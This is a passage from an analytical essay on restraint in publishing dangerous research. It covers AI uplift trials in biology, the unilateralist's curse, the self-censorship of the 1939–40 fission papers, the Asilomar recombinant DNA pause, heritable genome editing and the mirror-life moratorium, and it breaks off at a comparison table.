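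Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of them (41%) succeeded, so bad choices explained much of the failure. But the 29 may have been the more able participants, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than this figure suggests. Practical skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 failed despite having a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

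Smaller laboratory trials have been largely inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including an eight-person trial that found no evidence of a benefit from AI and a ten-person trial whose results tended to favour it.

The benefit is much clearer for computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which 57 novices answered questions and wrote code with or without models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, so novices using AI still got most answers wrong. That is roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, appears to be a ratio of odds.

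The Virology Capabilities Test, one part of that trial, consists of specialised questions about laboratory troubleshooting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1%, and that the best model in the test's first results scored 43.8%. That model was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It outscored 94% of the virologists, according to the AI evaluator METR (2026). In the trial, novices with AI averaged 27.7% on the test and novices without it averaged 5.1%, though the trial and the study of virologists may not have used identical questions.

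The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could also use o3, so a model that beat nearly all the specialists on the troubleshooting test did not make beginners significantly better at finishing the laboratory work. The troubleshooting test measures how well a model answers questions that experts have written in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, and neither kind of question-and-answer test measures manual skill. Test designers are trying to make their tests more like ordinary laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data, because tests built around the selected images in published papers may not reflect how ambiguous real results are.

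A laboratory trial measures what people manage to do, but it takes so long that the models it tests are old by the time the results appear. The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out in February 2026. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who can ask a model better questions and spot more of its errors.

The newest trial tested planning, with no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes novices who had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either a pre-release version of Reflection's Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The company, which was preparing to release Beam, concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The evidence for this is thin, because the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and there was no comparison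 group working without AI. Reflection says that it has begun laboratory trials with more capable models. Until results from such trials are available, the best laboratory evidence concerns models from mid-2025, and the small effect found then may not hold for newer ones.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A finding that helps attackers may help defenders more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for comparing the two effects. They wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear of misuse. Some critics of the delay argued that openness makes software safer, and Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know whether the same was true of AI.

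Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If not, they ask whether attackers could use it, which depends on whether they would read and understand the publication and on how much money, equipment and further knowledge they would need. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe rule out the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

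Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. For them, the framework also includes how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

By most of these criteria, publishing a flaw in ordinary software tends to favour defenders, provided that the maker is told first and has time to prepare. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers limited protection. The maker can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

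Publishing a finding about how to make a pathogen more dangerous has a much worse balance of benefit and harm. Fewer attackers could have discovered it themselves, so publication may help them more. Defenders may be unable to develop a remedy, as decades of failed attempts at an HIV vaccine show. If they do find one, they still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The dispute over the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 arose from the same concern.

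A software repair protects only the computers on which it is installed. Microsoft issued a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable unpatched computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Other flaws are built into physical objects. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys.

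Some biological findings help defenders quickly. Moderna settled on the design of its coronavirus vaccine within days of the genome's publication in January 2020, although regulators did not authorise it until December. Smallpox already has an effective vaccine, and some governments keep stocks of it. A paper on horsepox, a related virus, therefore puts people at less risk than a similar paper on a disease with no vaccine, but the stocks protect people only if health workers can deliver them in time.

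Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more often than publishing software flaws does. AI that imitates people often exploits useful habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. In a case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive. A software update cannot remove this kind of trust. Software that detects AI output may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it.

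The framework covers only deliberate misuse, so the wider benefits of open science have to be judged separately. It also assesses each part of a publication separately, which matters for comparing AI with biology. A scientific insight mostly helps capable groups that nearly had it already. Code helps people who could not have written it, and a model's weights help people who could not have paid to train the model. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the results of the developers' skill without having to learn that skill. The premise that findings give would-be misusers something they lacked is therefore easier to defend for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability than for a written method in biology. This holds at least while AI advice does little to make beginners competent in a laboratory.

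## Why restraint by one team or one country may not hold

The third premise is that restraint by one team or state does not keep a dangerous finding from being published. If one team withholds a finding, another can often make and publish the same one, even when every team is careful and means well.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) name the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen when any one of many well-meaning actors can do it alone. In one of their invented examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

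Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and that each of N teams has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish it. If the teams decide independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If each team decides correctly 95% of the time (p = 0.05), the chance of publication is 23% for five teams, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50.

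This can happen even if no team is reckless or biased. In the model, each team's estimate of the value of publishing is the true value plus a random error, so the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the team with the highest estimate decides the outcome. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

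A vote removes most of the danger. If five teams with p = 0.05 agree to follow the majority, a harmful publication requires at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. Giving every team a veto would make harmful publications even rarer but would also block some beneficial ones. If each of the five wrongly objects to a beneficial publication 5% of the time, at least one of them blocks it 23% of the time. Treaty talks that require consensus have the same weakness.

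Voting works only if the teams know about one another and the losing side complies. Telling other teams about a finding may also spread it. It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out anyone who thought it a bad idea and so never developed the ability, which makes approval more likely.

Teams that cannot communicate can set themselves a higher bar for publishing. A team's decision to publish makes a difference only if all the others have decided against it, and their decisions are evidence that the team is wrong. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two teams should go ahead only if its estimate of the value of doing so is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. For four teams, the threshold rises to one standard deviation. This approach works only if the teams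 know roughly how many others there are and all follow the same rule.

Real teams' judgments are correlated because the teams read the same papers and often trained in the same places. If five teams always reached the same verdict, the chance of a harmful publication would be 5%, and a vote would not lower it. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance that at least one would publish would be about 14%, compared with 23% if they always judged independently. But the chance that a majority would approve would rise from 0.1% to about 2.6%. Correlation makes the curse milder but a vote less useful, so a vote works better among people with different training and interests.

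Some critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse matters much in practice. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often catch individual mistakes. A chemist who mistakenly sends a drug candidate with side effects on to testing does little harm, because the testing takes years. Dangerous findings often involve a small chance of extreme harm, a weakly regulated field and a new technology, which are the three cases where Armstrong thinks the curse matters most.

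*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action is mostly beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues had already considered this objection, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that scholars used to be too deferential, which the curse helped offset, whereas modern science rewards originality. This is plausible, but they don't count good and bad unilateral acts to support it.

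National law does not remove the unilateralist's curse either. Even if every scientist obeys the law at home, the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

### Weakest links, races and assurance problems

In the unilateralist's curse, everyone wants the common good and disagrees only about how to achieve it. Restraint can also fail for reasons that a vote will not fix.

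In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the laxest party. If nine countries contain a contagious virus perfectly and a tenth does not, an outbreak can start in the tenth and spread to the rest. Stricter rules in the nine would not prevent this, so the money, training or pressure has to go to the tenth.

In a race, each party gains by moving first, whatever the others do. In an assurance problem, each party would hold back if it were sure the others would too, but it fears being the only one. The table gives illustrative payoffs for two parties, A and B, with A's payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

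| Choices | Race | Assurance problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A goes ahead, B holds back | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| A holds back, B goes ahead | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Both go ahead | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The only difference is the reward for going ahead alone. In the race, A does better by going ahead whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or goes ahead (2 instead of 1). B reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back is worth little because each gains by breaking it. The solution is to change the payoffs, here with a penalty of more than one point on anyone who goes ahead, if verification catches cheats.

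In the assurance problem, A prefers to hold back if B does. Going ahead is the safe choice because it always gives A a value of 2. Holding back gives A an average value of 1 + 2q, where q is the chance that B holds back, so it is better only when q is above one half. Both sides need good evidence about each other, such as from inspections or a delay that both can observe, rather than penalties.

### The fission papers, 1939–1940

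Physicists met several of these problems at once when they discovered that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking since 1933 about how a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and interviews. British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and it would not have worked by the methods he then had in mind. They also found the idea of secrecy alien.

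News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi of Columbia University put the chance at about 10%, and he answered Leo Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by preparing for it.

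On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. He warned that fission might lead to bombs and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission experiments, but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the Paris team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he had the journal delay them. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of majority rule, but the French physicists had no part in the decision.

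On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate.

Joliot's team answered that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an inaccurate news story had made it seem that the main result was already out in America. Weart lists their other reasons. They thought a bomb was many years away, and Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees, or that private copies of papers would stay out of Germany. They also feared losing the money they needed to develop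 nuclear power if others published first.

The Paris team's doubts about other laboratories were an assurance problem, and a letter from Fermi or another leading physicist might have eased them. The team's fear of losing credit and funding also made it partly a race. Weisskopf's plan protected credit but not funding. On 7 April the Paris team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Columbia group gave up on restraint and published too. The French estimate appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

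Secrecy came later and piecemeal. After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In early 1940 Szilard held back a paper on how a reactor might work. That spring Fermi's department head persuaded him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission.

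In June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson that reported the first step towards plutonium. Protests over the letter helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was already asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists. The committee cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest privately. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement.

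Breit had several advantages over Szilard. France was falling, so the danger was obvious. His committee had the authority of the National Research Council behind it, which two refugees lacked. He told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. He also had to win over the editors and scientists of only one country.

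### What the silence achieved

The case that secrecy hampered Germany rests mainly on Fermi's unpublished measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists tested graphite, a form of carbon, in January 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published his figure, the course of the war might conceivably have been different.

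Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that the Germans were right about the graphite they had. Its neutron absorption cross-section, a measure of how likely it is to absorb neutrons, was 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purified graphite that the Americans developed in 1942 and 3.2 for pure carbon. Boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons strongly, accounted for much of the difference. American manufacturers could use an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, but Germany had no such supply and was short of coke even for making steel.

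By 1942 the German army knew that its graphite contained some boron, but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure graphite was worth looking for, but they would still have had to find or make it. Park and colleagues have the better evidence on the materials. Nobody can know whether Germany would have searched harder in 1940 if it had seen the figure.

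Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that Germany never started a bomb programme. They think it might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. They also find that German scientists learned about the route to plutonium from McMillan and Abelson's letter. American self-censorship therefore came just too late to keep one of the most useful clues from Germany, which still did not act on it. The historian Mark Walker disagrees about the German scientists, arguing that they worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. In neither account is American secrecy the main reason that Germany had no bomb.

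Silence about fission research drew Soviet attention to it, a clear case of an attention hazard. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for new work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library. The Americans also did little to hide their secrecy. *Time* magazine reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* was appearing half as often.

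Stalin had sources other than Flerov's letter. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains that a spy's copy of a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. Officials did nothing with it at first. More intelligence, about German work, arrived before Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942. An archive's summary of a later letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports. The missing papers probably mattered less to Stalin than the spies' reports.

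Open publication had also helped Soviet scientists. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov asked the defence commissar to organise work on atomic weapons, citing recent research papers, most of them foreign (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Such papers had already explained the science behind the work that the silence in publishing revealed.

### Independent rediscovery

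A common objection is that restraint is pointless because somebody else will soon find the same thing. Plenty of evidence supports this. The Paris and Columbia teams detected fission neutrons within weeks of each other. Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any other country's, according to a study by the RAND research institute described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. In the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

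But rediscovery can take years, even with help from spies. American scientists found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1951. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that Soviet scientists reached the same idea in early 1954, although Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them, had passed on much of the early American work. Three years may be enough to prepare a defence or negotiate an agreement.

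The more teams are looking for a discovery, the less one team can delay it by keeping its own results secret. Suppose a team working alone would take ten years on average to make a discovery, with the same chance of success at every moment. Five such teams working independently would produce the first success after two years on average, and fifty would do so after about ten weeks.

Scientists can overestimate how many rivals they have. Fermi and the French both believed that physicists everywhere were working on fission neutrons, but Weart finds that only their two groups were doing that kind of experiment, so a pact between them would have covered all of it. Some discoveries that look independent also rely on earlier publications. In 1941 two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, using a method that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain the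 year before. Peierls later recalled wondering whether to publish it.

A second discoverer may also keep quiet. Chemists in California wrote up their discovery of plutonium in January 1941, several months after Turner had predicted it, and withheld the paper until 1946. Rediscovery is therefore a stronger objection to silence by one team than to a joint arrangement that includes all the likely discoverers. A joint arrangement also fails if a capable team outside it makes the same discovery.

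AI could make rediscovery faster, though not equally in every field. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that the cost of producing a hypothesis is approaching zero while physical experiments remain expensive. Many more teams may then be able to reach a finding that needs only a computer, and any of them could release it. One team's restraint is likely to last longer when a finding needs rare equipment or years of laboratory work. The third premise is therefore stronger for software and AI methods than for difficult experimental biology.

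### When people believe they are in a race

Another objection is that talk of a race can create one. The payoff table shows that this can happen in an assurance problem, where both sides prefer mutual restraint but each will go ahead if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. A politician who persuades the public that a rival will never stop can therefore bring about the outcome both sides wanted to avoid. In a true race, such talk changes little, because each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does.

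Fear of a German bomb led the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat to abandon his restraint. He had realised in 1939 that fission could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he told colleagues in Britain. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. If Popp and colleagues are right, the Allies were racing against a programme that did not exist, though they could not have known this in 1939.

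The hydrogen bomb is a more mixed case. Advocates of an American bomb argued in 1949 and 1950 that the Soviet Union might be ahead, and President Truman approved the work in January 1950. Holloway notes that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the first Soviet test in August 1953. Intelligence about American research had prompted the Soviet work, and Truman's decision and the later American tests made it more urgent. But the Soviet programme was real, and nothing in this history shows that Stalin would have stopped if Truman had.

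Governments and companies now make similar claims about AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that they use the threat of foreign rivals to justify removing safeguards, and that removing them gains very little. By one measure the paper cites, the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so such a short-lived lead is a poor reason to give up safety rules.

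The same figures show that stopping alone is risky, because a close rival could soon take the lead. Abiri's argument is therefore a stronger case against abolishing safeguards than for a unilateral halt. It also leaves open whether the United States and China face a race or an assurance problem. Public statements cannot settle this, since a government that planned to cheat would also claim to be willing to stop if the other side did. A better test is to offer a small, reciprocal limit that both sides can check, and see whether the other government accepts it.

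## Pauses agreed among scientists

The fourth premise is that joint arrangements work better than separate ones and that their drawbacks are acceptable. The simplest joint arrangement is a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research. Scientists can call one within weeks, without waiting for a parliament or a treaty, so it is one of the few responses that can keep pace with new findings.

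A pause usually begins when a few prominent researchers publish a letter or a conference issues a statement. Neither has legal force. Other scientists comply because they share the worry, or because they could lose grants, publications and their reputation if they broke the pause. It ends on a set date, when agreed conditions are met, or when people stop observing it. A pause can work in an assurance problem, where each laboratory will hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. It is much weaker in a race, because the organisers cannot penalise a laboratory that goes ahead.

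### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain might spread disease or cause cancer. Participants at a conference that summer raised the concern with the US National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments.

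In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in work with other animal DNA. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they called for an international meeting early the next year. The pause was therefore narrow and had a rough date for review. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who led the field and had the most to lose by waiting.

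Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim that everyone complied can only mean that no breach became known.

The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment, ranging from laboratory coats and no eating at the bench to air locks and showers on leaving.

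Participants also proposed a biological barrier: using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A moderate-risk experiment needed both a weakened organism and a restricted laboratory, so that if one safeguard failed, the other could still work. A few experiments stayed on hold, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The scientists expected to raise or lower the risk ratings of experiments as they learned more.

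In mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines. For one class of weakened bacteria, on average only one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed, but private companies were free to ignore the guidelines. Britain had started separately, with a government working party that reported a month before Asilomar. In 1976 it set up an advisory group that included trade union and public members. From 1978 the law required laboratories to notify the authorities of such work, whoever funded it.

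In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Researchers then learned from experience that the hazards were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules. The pause had held up work at most laboratories for seven months, and at some for longer. It is good evidence that scientists will stop briefly when leaders in the field ask them to, but it does not show that a pause can prevent a disaster, because the research turned out not to threaten one.

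### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, although the treaty against them was about to take effect. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons, which containment rules for honest researchers could not prevent.

Most participants came from North America and Western Europe, and nearly all were specialists in the field. Luis Campos, a historian of science, calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, in *MIT Technology Review*. He says that technical talks dominated, that nobody discussed who would be affected, and that participants started writing guidelines only after the lawyers raised liability.

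The public intervened later, in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents studied the question for months and recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards, and the city made those safeguards law in 1977. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong that no proposed federal, state or local control became law. The panel's recommendation is also evidence against the fear that outsiders would simply have banned the work.

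In February 2025, fifty years after the first conference, scientists and others met again at Asilomar for a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. The organisers put weapons and AI on the programme and invited ethicists and security specialists. Participants signed public appeals, including one for controls on hazardous biological data and another against creating mirror life.

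### Heritable human genome editing

Editing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm produces changes that a child can pass on to later generations. Patrick and Barton (2024) write in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* that the tool CRISPR-Cas9 has made genetic engineering cheaper, faster and more precise. It also made heritable editing feasible for many laboratories.

In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. Its organisers allowed laboratory research on embryos, but declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The organisers set no date and named nobody to decide when these conditions had been met.

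He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019. He Jiankui had tried to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling the gene *CCR5*. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already wash sperm to prevent a father from infecting his child, so the children ran the risks of editing for little medical benefit. He Jiankui's own data suggested that the edits did not match the natural mutation known to protect people, and that some cells might not have been edited.

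More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and provincial investigators found that he had forged ethics documents and avoided supervision. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and also convicted two colleagues. Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but set no criminal penalty. The government added one to the criminal code, effective in 2021.

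The reaction abroad was less decisive. Organisers of a second summit, already gathering in Hong Kong, called the work irresponsible but also suggested planning a route towards future clinical trials. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries made a firmer proposal in *Nature*, that governments pledge to allow no such pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each government could then decide for itself after public notice and debate.

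The 2015 statement failed in its main purpose, and nobody can undo the result. It also gave scientists who heard about the project nowhere to report it. At least one American scientist learned of the first pregnancy months before it became public and objected privately, but nobody raised a public alarm.

No further birth has become publicly known since the third child, however, even though many fertility clinics could attempt one. A Russian biologist who announced similar plans in 2019 did not go ahead after his health ministry called them premature. This apparent partial success is probably due more to the Chinese court and to national bans than to the summit. Parents also have little reason to want the procedure, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead. A clinic that broke the rules today would also have a strong reason to hide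 it. The restraint may not last, since several American start-ups announced in 2025 that they would work towards editing embryos.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can take two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things build their DNA from right-handed molecules and their proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would be an organism made entirely of the opposite forms. No such organism exists, and nobody can yet build even an ordinary bacterium from scratch.

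About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington in February 2019 to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they found the idea of mirror bacteria thrilling. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was present. The doubts came from outside the field. That year the charity Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life. In 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, who consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping they would find a mistake, but they found none.

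In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium or respond too weakly. Viruses and many other natural enemies of bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread like an invasive species.

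The group thought that matching containment to risk, as Asilomar had recommended, would not be enough here. Laboratories have accidents, and if someone made a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium, others could remove the weakness fairly easily. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to refuse such projects, and wanted work to stop short of a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They proposed no new limits on mirror molecules made for other purposes, some of which could become longer-lasting drugs.

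Several people who had wanted to build mirror cells joined the warning. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two of them, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, and notes that the warning's authors included recipients of a three-million-dollar grant for such work. Adamala said that virtually everyone interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. As in 1974, nobody is checking whether scientists keep to the agreement. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism now and that experts think making one is 10 to 30 years away. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a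 viable mirror cell.

Scientific and advisory bodies have largely backed the warning:

- Signatories at the 2025 Asilomar meeting urged that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly rules out severe risks, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- Experts at a conference in Paris in June 2025 agreed that mirror organisms should not be created and asked funders to refuse support, the Institut Pasteur reports. Many scientists wanted formal regulation as well.
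- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium, as The Biologist also reports.
- The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and put it within reach of more people.

Funders have differed in how far they restrict mirror-life research. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has announced that it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In July 2026 the U.S. Government included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but the ban does not cover private funding. The United Kingdom's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist. An international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank,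 is drafting policy recommendations. One of its four co-chairs leads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Chinese participation matters because a pact among American allies alone could, in the view of Kalra and colleagues, provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

Some scientists think the danger of mirror bacteria is overstated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would compete badly with natural bacteria and struggle to survive. Others point out that some natural sugars already come in both mirror-image forms, even on pathogens, and that immune systems recognise both. Adamala and colleagues respond to the survival argument that bacteria can also live on nutrients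 that have no handedness. Both sides are reasoning from theory. Participants at a September 2025 workshop noted that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

Researchers can gather some of that evidence safely. The Institut Pasteur suggests putting natural bacteria into a mirror-image chemical environment, which by symmetry should give the same result as putting mirror bacteria into ours.

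Other critics worry about the effect on neighbouring research. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, notes in a *Nature* comment (Zhu, 2025) that dozens of groups, some at drug companies, have studied them over the past three decades. The sharpest disagreement is over the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that builds a cell's proteins. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks getting from a ribosome to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks the two are far apart, and expects mirror ribosomes to make useful drugs more efficiently than chemists can. Ellington, who doubts the danger, told the workshop that the ribosome might be a red line. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists hold this view but does not adopt it.

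### Five conditions for a pause

The three cases differ on five conditions that plausibly affect whether a voluntary pause holds.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Heritable editing, 2015 | Mirror life, 2024 |
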